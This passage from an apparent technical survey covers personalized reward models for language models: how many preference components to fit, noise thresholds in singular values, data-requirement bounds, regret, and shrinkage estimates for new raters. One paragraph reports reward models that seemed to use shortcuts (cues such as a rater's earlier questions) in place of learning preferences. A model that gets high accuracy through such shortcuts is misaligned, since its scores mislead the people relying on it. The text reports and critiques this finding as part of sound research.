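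Neither of these unsupervised methods looks for what raters disagree about. LoRe, PReF and RBD do, because their training data record who made each comparison. In Barreto and colleagues' simulation, personal weights helped only when training used this information. None of the studies by Wang, Luo, Movva, Wojtowicz and their colleagues compares named attributes with jointly learned components on the same raters, so they don't show which would better predict an individual's choices between language-model responses.

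## How many components do raters' disagreements need?

Fitting a weighted sum requires choosing K, the number of components. Bose and colleagues searched between 2 and 50 components, while Shenfeld and colleagues used six on one dataset and eight on another. Some comparisons keep default settings. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026), for example, ran PReF with sixteen components and LoRe with eight. These numbers are modelling choices, and people may differ in more ways or fewer.

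### Choosing K by held-out accuracy

The usual way to choose the number of components, K, is to fit the model with several values and keep the one that best predicts held-out comparisons. Bose and colleagues did this but did not report which K they chose. Shenfeld and colleagues plotted the results for simulated versions of PRISM's participants, using 40 answers from each new rater. The AUC rose as they added components, but rose little beyond six.

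That result depends on the 40 answers. By standard large-sample theory, fitting one more weight from n answers without a penalty adds about 1/(2n) to the expected loss on a new comparison. Suppose a component typically changes a rater's reward differences by d, on pairs where her choice would otherwise be close to even. Including it lowers the loss by about d²/8, so it only helps if d is greater than 2/√n. Near an even choice, a reward difference of d moves the choice probability by d/4, so the component has to move her probabilities by at least

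1 / (2√n).

The standard error of a proportion near 50% is 16 percentage points with 10 answers, 8 points with 40 and 1.6 points with 1,000. The best number of components for the same raters could therefore be two when each has answered 10 questions and ten when each has answered 1,000. A penalty on the weights reduces the estimation error that an extra component adds, but that error still depends on the amount of data.

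Components that change the strength of a preference but not its direction also don't affect held-out accuracy. If a component lowers Ruth's probability of choosing A from 0.9 to 0.7, the model predicts the same choice with or without it. Overlapping components may add little beyond what the others capture. Eldagla and colleagues gave their simulated raters tastes over ten concepts, but RBD's accuracy stopped improving at K = 4. On real raters from Community Alignment, its lead over the base reward model was about the same at every K they tried from 1 to 20.

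### The elbow in the singular values

A developer can also estimate K from the table of answers before training a reward model. They compute the table's singular values, sort them from largest to smallest, and look for an elbow, the point where a steep drop turns into a slow decline. They then keep the components before the elbow.

Shenfeld and colleagues plotted the 50 largest values for their simulated PRISM table and found that the elbow matched the point where the AUC levelled off. They suggest that the elbow could replace some of the trial and error in choosing K. The agreement is a good reason to use about six components for this table, but both results come from the same answers, all given by GPT-4o.

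To produce the table, Shenfeld and colleagues selected 2,262 controversial prompts. For each, they had another language model revise an existing response to suit a randomly chosen participant. They then gave GPT-4o the profiles of 50 participants and had it pick the response that each would probably prefer. A profile contained demographic details, a statement of the person's values, and ratings of how much they cared about eight qualities, such as creativity and factuality. The elbow at six therefore reflects how GPT-4o turns such profiles into choices, and real people with the same profiles might disagree in more or different ways. Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2024) report in *PersonalLLM* that a language model asked to play personas produces more uniform preferences than people have.

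Some large singular values do not come from disagreement between raters. If 200 raters judge 500 pairs and the answers are coded as 0 and 1, the average answer is about 0.5. A table with 0.5 in every cell has a singular value of 158, which is larger than most real differences between raters would produce. Subtracting 0.5 from every answer removes this pattern. The published PReF algorithm does not include this step, so one of its components may partly reflect the coding. Pairs on which nearly everyone agrees create another large pattern, which the developer can remove by subtracting each pair's average answer.

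The spectrum (the sorted list of singular values) also describes choices, while K counts components of the reward. Fan and colleagues point out that applying σ to a low-rank table changes both the directions and the number of its patterns. Suppose two raters care only about detail, with weights of 1 and 3, and judge two pairs whose responses differ in detail by 1 and 3. The reward differences are 1 and 3 for the first rater and 3 and 9 for the second, which form a table of rank one. The choice probabilities are 0.73 and 0.95 for the first rater and 0.95 and 0.9999 for the second. Subtracting 0.5 from each probability gives a table with singular values of 0.84 and 0.11, so its rank is two. The extra pattern appears because a probability can't rise above 1, however strong the preference.

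This effect is strongest when raters always choose the response with the higher reward, as role-playing language models may nearly do. Suppose many such raters have weights on detail and warmth that are spread evenly across all directions, and the pairs they judge also differ evenly in all directions. Two components generate every choice, but the singular values of the matrix of choices come in pairs with relative sizes 1, 1/3, 1/5 and so on. The first pair accounts for 81% of the squared variation and the second for 9%. An elbow after the first two singular values would therefore give the correct number of components, but a developer who kept enough components to explain 95% of the variation would keep far too many.

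### Noise and weak components

Random choices make the problem worse. Suppose again that 200 raters all judge the same 500 pairs. Each answer is a 0 or a 1, so when the choices are close to even, the noise in each cell has a standard deviation of about 0.5. If everyone answered by tossing a coin, there would be no components to find, but the table would almost certainly have 200 nonzero singular values, spread between about 4.1 and 18.3. Counting the nonzero values would therefore give 200 components.

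A real component has to stand out from this background. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, calculated when it does. For a table with n rows and m columns, where n is at most m, and normally distributed noise of variance 1/m, they show that a component separates from the noise only if its own singular value exceeds (n/m)^(1/4). If the noise has standard deviation τ instead, we multiply this threshold by τ√m, which gives

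τ(nm)^(1/4).

A component that shifts choice probabilities by a typical amount s (the root mean square over all raters and pairs) has a singular value of s√(nm). It is therefore visible only if

s > τ / (nm)^(1/4).

In the example, τ is 0.5 and nm, the number of answers, is 100,000, so the threshold is 0.5/17.8 = 0.028. A component that moves choice probabilities by less than about three percentage points does not show up in the spectrum.

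The same theorem gives the largest singular value of the noisy table and how closely the estimated rater weights match the true ones. The last column shows that match as a squared correlation.

| Typical shift in choice probability | Component's true singular value | Largest singular value in the noisy table | Match with raters' true weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 6.3 | 18.3 | 0 |
| 0.03 | 9.5 | 18.3 | 0.15 |
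| 0.05 | 15.8 | 21.2 | 0.75 |
| 0.10 | 31.6 | 34.4 | 0.95 |

A shift of 0.05 could mean that half the raters choose the first response 55% of the time and the other half 45%. At this size, the component is clearly visible in the spectrum. At 0.03, the component is just above the threshold, but its singular value is almost the same as the largest one from noise alone, so nobody could pick it out by eye. At 0.02, the leading pattern contains no information about the component.

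These formulas describe very large tables, so the numbers are approximate for 200 raters. Real answers also have less noise on pairs where most people agree. But the threshold explains why an elbow shows only how many components are strong enough to see, which may be fewer than the ways in which people differ. More may appear if the researcher adds raters or pairs. Halving the threshold takes 16 times as many answers, for example from four times as many raters judging four times as many pairs.

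### Missing answers

Few people would judge 500 pairs. If we have a random 5% of the answers, each rater has judged about 25 pairs and each pair has about 10 raters. We can still use the formula if we subtract 0.5 from each answer, put zeros in the empty cells and multiply the known entries by 20. Each cell then has the right value on average, but the standard deviation of the noise rises from 0.5 to 0.5/√0.05 = 2.24. The threshold becomes 2.24/17.8 = 0.126, so a component has to shift choice probabilities by about 13 percentage points.

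The threshold is easier to use in the form

0.5 / (answers per rater × answers per pair)^(1/4).

A researcher could detect a component that shifts probabilities by five percentage points by collecting 100 answers from each rater and 100 for each pair. Shenfeld and colleagues' simulated PRISM data have about 73 answers per rater and 50 per pair. If GPT-4o's answers were as noisy as coin tosses, components with a typical shift below about 6 points would be undetectable. GPT-4o is probably more consistent than that, but in a table like this from real people, many small differences in taste could go undetected after the sixth component.

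This limit applies to methods that use only the table. LoRe and RBD also use embeddings, which capture how similar responses are to each other, so they may detect weaker components if raters disagree in similar ways about similar responses. They may also miss strong components that the embeddings don't capture.

### Penalties on rank

Instead of trying several values of K, a developer can penalize the nuclear norm of the fitted table, which is the sum of its singular values. With a complete table and squared error, the best fit comes from subtracting a constant λ from each of the original table's singular values and setting any below λ to zero. The rank is the number of nonzero singular values left, so the developer chooses λ instead of K.

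In the example with 200 raters, a λ of 18.3 would remove the pure noise. But it would also shrink the observed singular value of a component with a typical shift of 0.05 from 21.2 to about 3, although the true value is 15.8. The penalty would understate how much raters disagree and, like the elbow, miss weak components. This is one reason Fan and colleagues correct their estimates after applying the penalty.

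Fan and colleagues cite a result that the nuclear norm equals half the smallest sum of squared weights and squared component scores that any factorization of the table can give. A developer can therefore start with a generous K and penalize both the weights and the scores, which will shrink the unnecessary components to zero. PReF penalizes only the weights. RBD penalizes the size of each rater's deviation, which makes the deviations smaller without favouring fewer components, and it keeps all K. According to Eldagla and colleagues, LoRe's released code can drop components during fitting.

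### Simulated raters with a built-in rank

Researchers often test these models on simulated raters because they know those raters' true preferences. But whoever designs the simulation also decides how many components the raters need.

The Attributes dataset of Shenfeld and colleagues uses seven pairs of opposite traits: verbose or concise, formal or informal, humorous or serious, engaging or unengaging, polite or rude, enthusiastic or demure, and confident or uncertain. Each simulated rater prefers two traits from different pairs, which gives 84 combinations. GPT-4o wrote responses with contrasting traits, then simulated each rater by following an instruction to prefer, for example, verbose and polite responses.

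If GPT-4o combines the traits additively, seven components with signed weights are enough, and an eighth could represent preferences it shows in every role. Because the dataset includes every combination of traits, the raters' weights vary equally in all seven directions. If the traits also have equally strong effects, the spectrum will have seven values of similar size followed by a sharp drop. Real people's tastes may range gradually from common to rare, with no clear cutoff for the number of components.

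The dataset is still a useful check on the method. Shenfeld and colleagues gave GPT-4 the responses at each end of the fitted components' main directions and asked it to describe the difference. Some of its descriptions, such as informal versus formal, matched the original traits, so PReF can recover tastes built into the data.

UF-P builds its raters from a few of the qualities on which UltraFeedback rates responses. In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained two language models as reward models on one version, UF-P-2. The models reached 97% and 99.8% accuracy on the training data when the prompt included a rater's earlier comparisons, but only 48% and 50%, no better than guessing, without them. Raters in this dataset disagree so strongly that almost any useful prediction has to depend on the rater.

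High accuracy doesn't guarantee that a model has learned what raters like. When Wang, Zhao and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected labels in raters' earlier comparisons, the models kept 86% of their correct predictions on average across the tests. A model that had learned from the choices should have reversed many of its predictions. The researchers suspect that the models used shortcuts, such as which questions a rater had asked before. A weighted sum fits the choices directly and would respond to the swap, but the result shows that a few artificial types of rater can be easy to tell apart without learning their preferences.

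### LoRe's results on PersonalLLM

Zollo and colleagues build simulated raters from existing reward models instead of using role-playing. Their dataset, PersonalLLM, contains 10,402 prompts with eight responses each, and ten reward models score every response. A rater's reward is a weighted sum of the ten scores. Bose and colleagues drew the weights from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces non-negative weights that sum to one. Its parameter α controls how evenly the weight is spread across the ten models.

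Bose and colleagues simulated 1,000 seen raters with 45 comparisons each and 1,000 unseen raters with nine each. The table shows their results for unseen raters and the typical number of reward models contributing to each rater's preferences, calculated as one divided by the expected sum of squared weights. That number would be ten if every weight were 0.1.

| Setting | Reward models per rater | One shared reward | VPL | PAL | LoRe |
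|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very diverse (α = 0.001) | 1.01 | 86.4% | 86.5% | 86.5% | 93.3% |
| Moderately diverse (α = 0.01) | 1.09 | 87.2% | 84.1% | 87.1% | 93.6% |
| Near uniform (α = 0.1) | 1.8 | 93.1% | 92.8% | 91.8% | 96.1% |

In the most diverse setting, LoRe made about half as many errors as a single reward function shared by all raters. This is evidence that the method works when its assumptions hold. Bose and colleagues did not give LoRe the ten reward models, and a linear function of another model's embedding might not have been able to reproduce the differences between them.

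But ten components describe all of these raters exactly, however many there are, and no rater has a taste that the others lack. The weights are also simplex weights, as in LoRe. In the "very diverse" setting, almost every rater follows just one of the ten reward models, so an unseen rater is nearly a copy of about 100 seen raters. Even the "near uniform" raters typically rely on only about two of the models.

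The comparisons are also easy. Each one compares the responses that a simulated rater scores highest and lowest out of eight, and the rater always chooses the higher-scoring one. A single reward function can predict 86.4% of these choices, which suggests that the ten reward models mostly agree about which responses are very good or very bad. Real people often compare responses they like about equally, and they don't always give the same answer twice.

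This experiment uses no choices made by people, so LoRe would have reached 93.3% however many components real tastes need. It is also unclear whether the formatting fault that Eldagla and colleagues found in LoRe's released code affected the PersonalLLM results.

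## How much data does sharing save, and under what conditions?

Suppose 1,000 raters each have a reward function that is linear in an embedding of 4,096 numbers. Fitting them separately means estimating 1,000 × 4,096 = 4,096,000 parameters. A shared model with eight components has 8 × 4,096 = 32,768 parameters for the components and 8 × 1,000 = 8,000 for the raters' weights on them. The total is 40,768, or about 41 per rater instead of 4,096.

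With N raters, the shared model has an average of 8 + 32,768/N numbers per rater. This is about 336 for 100 raters and just over eight for a million. With eight raters or fewer, the shared model has more numbers than the separate models combined.

A hundredfold drop in unknowns suggests a saving in data but doesn't prove one. Separate models may need far fewer than 4,096 comparisons each if a penalty keeps them simple and most directions of the embedding hardly affect real choices. The count also assumes that eight components are enough. If they aren't, the shared model has fewer unknowns only because it leaves out some of what people want. Finally, a component can be learned from raters' choices only if some of them care about it. Theorems about data requirements need assumptions that address these problems.

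### More raters or more comparisons per rater

Barreto and colleagues prove a bound for any model that tailors its predictions to the rater, whether or not it is a weighted sum. They draw N raters at random from a population and collect n comparisons from each. For a fixed model, they then ask how far its average loss on these data can be from its average loss over the whole population. With the loss scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the difference is at most

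(1/3N) [g + √(g² + 18gN(V_within/n + V_between))], where g = ln(2/δ),

with probability at least 1 − δ. V_within measures how much the loss varies among one rater's comparisons, and V_between measures how much the average loss varies from rater to rater. Extra comparisons per rater reduce only the first kind of variation.

The table shows the bound for δ = 0.05, V_within = 0.04 and V_between = 0.01.

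| Raters | Comparisons from each | Total comparisons | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 0.043 |
| 100 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.042 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 0.011 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.006 |

With 100 raters, even unlimited comparisons hardly improve the bound, because 100 people may not be typical of the population. For a fixed total number of comparisons, the bound is lowest with one comparison per rater.

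The formula applies to a model chosen before seeing the data, so it doesn't mean that a developer can fit personal weights from one answer per person. For a fitted model, Barreto and colleagues replace g with a larger number that depends on how many meaningfully different models the developer could have fitted. Suppose the components are known and each person has eight weights, each of which can take ten values. A population of P people then allows 10^(8P) models, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 18P. The number of draws must be much larger than 18P for the bound to be small. The theorem allows the same person to be drawn repeatedly, so even with one comparison per draw, the developer would need many comparisons per person.

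By the same reasoning, personal weights can increase the amount of data needed. If everyone has the same preferences, a personalized model can't predict better than the best single reward function, but there are more such models to choose between, so the bound is generally worse. When people disagree, the best personalized model can be more accurate, and that gain may outweigh the extra estimation error.

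### The cost of the components and the cost of a rater

Other theorems use the shared structure directly. They split the error into a part from learning the components, which data from all raters helps to reduce, and a part from learning one rater's weights.

Chen and colleagues prove such a result for PAL-A when its shared map f is linear. Each rater compares n pairs of items, whose embeddings are random points on a sphere in D dimensions. For seen raters, the fitted model's expected loss exceeds that of the best model of the same form by at most the order of

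√((D² + KD + KN) / (Nn)),

ignoring logarithms. The D² comes from learning how people judge distance, KD from the K prototypes and KN from the raters' weights. When N is at least of the order of D², the bound reduces to √(K/n), so the comparisons needed per rater grow with K instead of D. The earlier result by Canal and colleagues, without prototypes, needed a number that grows with D.

For a full embedding with D = 4,096 and K = 8, the shared term per rater, D²/N, falls to eight only when there are about 2.1 million raters. LoRe's linear components avoid the D² term, at least in a count of unknowns, because they don't include a learned distance.

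For unseen raters, the corresponding bound is of the order of

√((D² + DK²) / N) + √(K/n).

The first term is the error in a new rater's predictions that comes from the components, and it shrinks only as the number of seen raters grows. The second depends on the new rater's own comparisons. The guarantee is very loose even when K is small. With D = 10, K = 3 and a loss that changes no faster than the reward difference, the theorem requires about 6.2 million seen raters to bring the first term below 0.1, and 2,700 comparisons from the new rater to do the same for the second. In Chen and colleagues' simulations, 40 comparisons were enough to predict new raters about as well as seen ones.

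### From reward estimates to chosen responses

A model with accurate rewards on its training data might still choose poor responses. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) therefore bounds the reward that a rater loses when a system acts on the estimated rewards. Its method fits the components and weights together by maximum likelihood. For each rater, it then chooses a policy, or way of responding, that does well even under the least favourable reward function compatible with the data.

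When the components are linear in the embedding, the rater's expected loss of reward compared with a target policy is at most of the order of

C √((K²D/N + K²) / n),

again ignoring logarithms. With K = 8, D = 4,096 and N = 1,000, the numerator is 262 + 64 = 326. By the same reckoning, a separate linear model would have 4,096, so the guaranteed saving is about thirteenfold, compared with a hundredfold in the parameter count. Because n is under a square root, halving the loss takes four times as many comparisons.

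C measures how well the training responses cover those that the target policy would give. If the policy gives some response up to 100 times as often as it appears in the data, C can be as large as 10, and the required number of comparisons can be 100 times larger. Sharing components doesn't reduce this increase. The choice formula adds further constants, which for rewards between −1 and 1 multiply the components' term under the square root by about 6,400 and the rater's term by about 70. The comparisons needed for each part grow by the same factors, so a developer can't use this guarantee, or those for low-rank tables, to work out how many to collect.

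Park and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee a loss smaller than the order of C√(K/n) in every case, so any method needs more comparisons from each rater as K grows to keep the same guarantee. Their upper bound for linear components has K² where this lower bound has K, and they leave open whether a better analysis could remove the difference.

A separate guarantee covers sorting raters into types. One part of its bound on the loss shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of comparisons, so halving that part takes 16 times as many comparisons. Another part comes from differences between raters of the same type, and more data can't remove it. Using more types reduces this second part but makes each type's reward function harder to estimate.

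### Sharing part of an adapter

Liu and colleagues analyse the shared low-rank adapters described earlier, in which rater i's parameter change is BWᵢ. If the adapted matrix has d₁ rows and d₂ columns, and B has k columns, the numbers to learn per rater are

kd₁/N + kd₂,

compared with k(d₁ + d₂) for separate adapters. With the earlier 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, that is a halving at best. If d₂ = 1, each Wᵢ is just a list of k weights, and the formula gives the 41 numbers per rater of the opening example.

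Their bound allows the raters' ideal parameter changes to be only approximately rank k, by including an error term for what the best rank-k approximation leaves out, both across all raters and for the rater in question. More comparisons don't reduce this error. Liu and colleagues summarize the part across all raters as roughly the fourth root of the average squared leftover per rater. If that average is 0.01, the fourth root is about 0.32, so the guarantee can be weak even when the shared structure is nearly right.

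In Liu and colleagues' theorem, as in Park and colleagues' result, the error bound shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons. The number of comparisons needed for a target error of ε therefore grows as 1/ε², so reducing the error from 0.1 to 0.05 takes four times as many. In their remark on sample complexity, Liu and colleagues state the growth as 1/ε, which would only double the number, but this doesn't follow from their theorem.

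The next table compares how the data requirements grow, using D = 4,096, K = 8 and 1,000 raters. It leaves out constants, logarithms and the target accuracy, so its numbers are not sample sizes.

| Result | Components, per rater | The rater's own part | Important conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | KD/N = 33 | K = 8 | None, but it isn't a guarantee |
| Chen and colleagues, seen raters | (D² + KD)/N = 16,810 | K = 8 | Linear map and random items |
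| Park and colleagues, linear components | K²D/N = 262 | K² = 64 | Correct model and varied weights |
| Liu and colleagues, square matrix | Kd₁/N = 33 | Kd₂ = 32,768 | Small leftover beyond rank K |

Values in the first numeric column fall as more raters join, but those in the second don't. A developer who wants better predictions for existing raters eventually has to ask them more questions, because recruiting more people mainly improves estimates of the shared components.

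### Why raters have to differ

Extra raters help only if their choices contain information about every component. A simple way to check is the second-moment matrix of the weights,

G = the average of wᵢwᵢᵀ over raters,

which has K rows and K columns. For any mixture v of the components, vᵀGv is the average of (wᵢ · v)². If it is zero, every rater's weights are perpendicular to v, and there is a direction in which nobody's preferences vary from zero.

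For Ruth, Sam and Tom, with weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0.5), G has 0.67 and 0.42 on its diagonal and −0.17 elsewhere. Its eigenvalues, the values of vᵀGv along its two main directions, are 0.75 and 0.33. Both are positive, so the three raters cover both components. Park and colleagues assume that the smallest eigenvalue is at least some constant divided by K, so no direction is too weakly represented.

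Now suppose every training rater has weights (a, 0), where a can differ between them. Each rater's reward is aφ₁(x, y), and the probability of choosing A over B is

σ(a[φ₁(x, A) − φ₁(x, B)]).

The second component, φ₂, does not appear in this formula, so any φ₂ fits the choices equally well, however many more comparisons the same people make. If φ₁ represents detail and φ₂ represents warmth, the model cannot learn φ₂ from these comparisons. G has a single nonzero entry, the average of a², so its smallest eigenvalue is zero.

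The failure appears with a new rater, Sam, who cares only about warmth. Suppose two responses both score 1 on detail, but one scores 3 on warmth and the other 1. Sam would choose the warmer response 88% of the time. A model whose only component is detail predicts 50%, whatever weight it gives that component for Sam. Training on Sam's comparisons can't fix this while the components stay frozen.

This failure can occur even when no weight is zero. If all raters have weights proportional to (1, 1), they reveal the sum of detail and warmth but neither one separately. Mixing the components with an invertible matrix, as in earlier sections, can turn this case into the previous one. Mixing can also change G's eigenvalues, so a developer can interpret a small eigenvalue only after fixing the scale of the components.

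In practice, a component is more likely to be rare among raters than absent. Suppose 1,000 raters make 41 comparisons each, but only ten of them care about warmth. Then only 410 of the 41,000 comparisons contain any information about the warmth component, which has 4,096 numbers to estimate. The average of 41 comparisons per rater doesn't reflect this shortage, which matters for people with rare tastes.

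Liu and colleagues use "diversity" in nearly the opposite sense to Park and colleagues. They call raters less diverse when the kth singular value of the raters' parameter changes is large, whereas Park and colleagues call raters diverse when the kth singular value of the weights is large. In both results, it helps if raters vary in all the shared directions and vary little outside them.

### Bounded and logarithmic regret

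In *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, Kang (2026) asks whether a system that learns while serving people will eventually stop making mistakes. In each round, a rater drawn at random from a fixed set brings a prompt. The system offers two or more responses, the rater picks one, and the system refits the components and every rater's weights by maximum likelihood. The learning is greedy, meaning that the system samples more often from responses it currently scores highly and doesn't deliberately try others to learn about them.

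Regret is the reward a rater loses when the system ranks the wrong response first. If it ranks B first among the earlier responses A, B and C, Ruth loses 1 because her reward is 2 for A and 1 for B. Sam and Tom each lose 2 because they prefer C. The average regret for that round is 1.67. Kang scores only the response that the system ranks first, even if the system offers the rater others.

Cumulative regret is the sum of the expected regret over T rounds. If it is bounded, it stays below a fixed number however long the system runs. If it grows with the logarithm of T, mistakes become rarer but the total keeps rising, by the same amount each time T grows tenfold.

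Kang's condition concerns components that could mislead the system. Take the true model and another model with nearly the same weights but different components, and suppose that the second would recommend wrong responses often enough to cause regret. Let g(x, y) be the difference between the two models' component scores, after subtracting each component's average for the prompt. The average of

gᵀGg

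must stay above some positive number for all such alternatives, even as their weights approach the true ones. Since gᵀGg is the average of (wᵢ · g)² over raters, this means that a misleading change in the components must noticeably change somebody's rewards. Raters therefore have to cover the component directions that can change the best response, but not necessarily every direction. A G with no zero eigenvalues is enough, provided this holds for every model under consideration.

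The theorem also assumes that

- the set of raters is finite;
- the true components and weights belong to the class of models that the system fits, which is closed and bounded;
- in every model in the class, each rater's best response beats all others by at least a fixed gap.

Under these assumptions and the diversity condition, greedy learning has bounded regret. The bound depends on the gap, because once every estimated reward is within half the gap of the truth, the system ranks the right response first and regret is zero, even though the estimates are still slightly wrong. For the same reason, if the data were collected in advance from a reference model, the number of comparisons needed for an expected regret of ε grows only with log(1/ε), compared with 1/ε² for Park and colleagues, who don't assume a gap. However, a language model can produce many near-identical responses, so the best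 one may not have a clear lead. Kang suggests treating imperceptible differences in quality as ties.

Bounded regret can still be large, because the constant in the theorem depends on the minimum gap in average loss between a misleading model and the true one when both are fitted to the choices. If that gap is 0.01 and the choices are between pairs of responses with rewards between −1 and 1, the constant is more than 18 million.

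Kang's second theorem covers learners that always sample each response with a probability within a fixed factor of the reference model's. If the diversity condition fails, every such learner has at least logarithmic regret in the worst case. The factor is about 55 when rewards lie between −2 and 2 and Kang's sampling parameter is 1. The theorem does not cover a learner that stops offering some responses altogether.

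However, the assumptions seem to make this second case impossible. If the condition failed, there would be pairs of models with ever closer weights and rewards that still recommended different responses. Because the class is closed and bounded, some of these pairs would converge to a pair in the class that gave every rater the same rewards but recommended different responses. That can't happen when each rater has a single best response. If so, the logarithmic bound is formally true but never applies. Kang's theorem for data collected in advance supports this reading, since it uses the other assumptions without the diversity condition.

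For the raters with weights (a, 0), G has a zero eigenvalue, but failing to learn warmth causes them no regret because warmth never affects which response they like best. It does harm later raters like Sam, whom a theorem about a fixed set of raters doesn't cover. Serving those later raters still requires variation among the training raters, as the failure case shows.

Kang tested whether regret stays bounded in a simulation with ten raters, ten components and 100 possible responses to each prompt. Over 400,000 rounds, cumulative regret rose to between about 38,000 and 41,000 and then nearly stopped rising. However, the system did not make its last mistake until round 102,781 at one sampling setting and round 379,720 at another, with one run per setting. Kang designed the simulation to have a reward gap and a G with no zero eigenvalues, and did not report a run in which the diversity condition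 failed.

This simulation also can't show that sharing saves data, because it uses as many components as raters. Each of the ten components is a 5 × 5 table of numbers, so the shared model has 250 numbers for the components and 100 for the weights. Ten separate reward functions of the same kind would need only 250. The shared model can represent any ten reward functions, so it doesn't restrict the raters' tastes.

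## How can a new rater's weights be estimated from few comparisons?

For a new rater, the components are already fixed and only her K weights are unknown. Estimating them is an ordinary logistic regression with K inputs, which has a single best fit and takes a fraction of a second. But a few yes-or-no answers provide little information about K weights, whichever algorithm is used.

### The information in one comparison

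Let Δ be the component scores of the first response minus those of the second, so that a rater with weights w chooses the first with probability p = σ(w · Δ). The log-likelihood of her answer is log p if she chooses the first response and log(1 − p) if she chooses the second. Its slope with respect to w is (1 − p)Δ in the first case and −pΔ in the second. Differentiating again gives the same result in both cases:

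−p(1 − p)ΔΔᵀ.

The negative of this matrix is the Fisher information in the comparison. The total information is the sum over separate comparisons, and with enough of them, its inverse is approximately the covariance matrix of the estimated weights.

The factor p(1 − p) is largest, at 0.25, when the rater is equally likely to choose either response. It falls to 0.09 when p = 0.9, because a predictable answer gives less information. The matrix ΔΔᵀ has rank one, so each answer gives information about the weights in only one direction. Responses A and B from the earlier example differ by (1, −0.5) on detail and warmth, so a choice between them gives information about the weight on detail minus half the weight on warmth, but none about the perpendicular combination.

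Suppose there are eight components, every difference has length one and every choice is nearly even. Each comparison then provides a total information of 0.25. If n comparisons cover the eight directions evenly, the information about each weight is n/32, and the weight's standard error is √(32/n), which is 1.8 after 10 comparisons and 0.8 after 50. An error of 1.8 is too large to tell Ruth from Tom, whose weights on detail are 1 and −1.

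These are best cases, since ten random directions rarely cover eight dimensions evenly. If the differences were normally distributed with the same average squared length, the expected variance would be 32/(n − 9), which gives standard errors of 5.7 and 0.9. With ten answers, even this formula understates the error. When choices are close to coin tosses, a counting argument gives a 98% chance that some set of eight weights matches all ten answers perfectly. Scaling up those weights then always improves the fit, so without a penalty no finite estimate is best.

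Knowledge about other raters prevents this. Suppose each weight has a standard deviation of 0.5 across the population. This prior provides 1/0.5² = 4 units of information per weight, and n comparisons raise the total to 4 + n/32. The last column of the table shows how often the resulting weights correctly predict the rater's choice on new pairs of the same kind, when the average rater would be indifferent between the two options.

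| Comparisons | Remaining standard deviation of each weight | Accuracy on new pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 10 | 0.48 | 53% |
| 50 | 0.42 | 55% |
| 100 | 0.37 | 56% |
| 384 | 0.25 | 58% |
| Unlimited | 0 | 60% |

Ten comparisons leave the developer almost as uncertain as before, but fewer comparisons are needed if the pairs have larger differences. If the differences were four times as large, each answer would be 16 times as informative when the rater is about equally likely to choose either option. Many choices would become predictable, though, so the average gain would be about tenfold. Ten such comparisons would reduce the standard deviation to 0.38, almost as much as 100 comparisons with the smaller differences.

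A developer can also choose which directions the comparisons measure. When the differences have length one, each comparison provides at most 0.25 units of information, whatever its direction. If all ten comparisons vary along one direction, the standard deviation there falls to 0.39 and stays at 0.5 in the other directions. This is worthwhile if that direction matters more than the others.

Choices depend only on the product of a rater's weights and the differences between the options in a pair, so raters become as easy to distinguish when their weights vary four times as much as when the options differ four times as much. Whether ten answers are enough therefore depends partly on how strongly people's tastes differ on the pairs they see.

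### Shrinking towards the population average

If μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the weights in the population, the most probable weights for a new rater maximize

log-likelihood of her answers − ½ (w − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(w − μ).

With no answers, this gives the population average. As answers come in, the estimate moves towards the weights that fit them best. If a weight has variance τ² in the population and her own unpenalized estimate has sampling variance V, the result is approximately

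ω × her own estimate + (1 − ω) × the population average, where ω = τ² / (τ² + V).

In the example, τ² is 0.25 and V is 3.2 after ten comparisons, so ω is 0.07. The estimate should move only 7% of the way from the average to the rater's own best fit. After 50 comparisons, it should move 28% of the way.

The estimate also depends on the values towards which a method shrinks a new rater's weights. RBD penalizes deviations from the population's weights, while PReF, by Shenfeld and colleagues, penalizes the size of the weights. PReF's penalty pulls the weights towards zero, where every response has the same reward, so the estimate for a rater with few answers can miss even preferences that almost everyone shares. That may be one reason for PReF's weak results on unseen simulated raters in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*.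 On the most diverse version of PersonalLLM, PReF predicted 94.4% of choices for seen raters but only 81.1% for unseen ones, while a single reward shared by all raters predicted 90.5% for unseen raters.

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, applies the shrinkage formula to a simpler problem. PRISM's participants scored responses from 0 to 100, and they used the scale differently. Raj takes the reward r from a single shared model and predicts rater i's score as

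αᵢr + βᵢ,

so that each rater has a personal slope and offset instead of K weights. The method first fits a line to each rater's scores by least squares. Because noise alone would make the fitted slopes differ, it estimates their true variance by subtracting the average sampling variance, then shrinks each slope towards the population's. It treats the offsets in the same way. Statisticians call this empirical Bayes, because the data supply the prior.

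Raj tested this on 1,394 real raters. The typical error on held-out scores was 25.5 points with one line for everyone, 23.7 with a separate line for each person and 23.3 with shrinkage, which is 8.58% lower than with the shared line. The improvement was 7.55% when the method predicted each rater's later scores from earlier ones. Shrinkage made predictions better for 71.9% of raters and worse for the other 28.1%.

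Separate lines needed 20 ratings per person to match the shared line. Shrinkage beat the shared line with five or more ratings per person, but did worse with about three. The shrinkage formula should never do worse on average if the variances are right, so the method probably misestimates how noisy such small samples are.

Most of the improvement came from shrinking the offsets, which alone reduced the error by 7.46%. Shrinking the slopes as well contributed another 1.04 percentage points. But an offset cancels when a rater compares two responses, and a positive slope never changes which response scores higher. The model therefore predicted 68.34% of pairwise choices correctly both with and without personal shrinkage. Raj's results support shrinking as a way to estimate individual differences, but they can't show that personal weights improve predictions of what people choose.

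### Choosing the questions

PReF tries to get more from each answer by selecting the pair about which it is most uncertain. After some answers, it computes

H = βI + Σ p(1 − p)ΔΔᵀ,

which is the information so far plus the penalty β on squared weights. For a candidate pair, the uncertainty in the predicted reward difference is proportional to

√(ΔᵀH⁻¹Δ),

and PReF asks about the pair for which this is largest.

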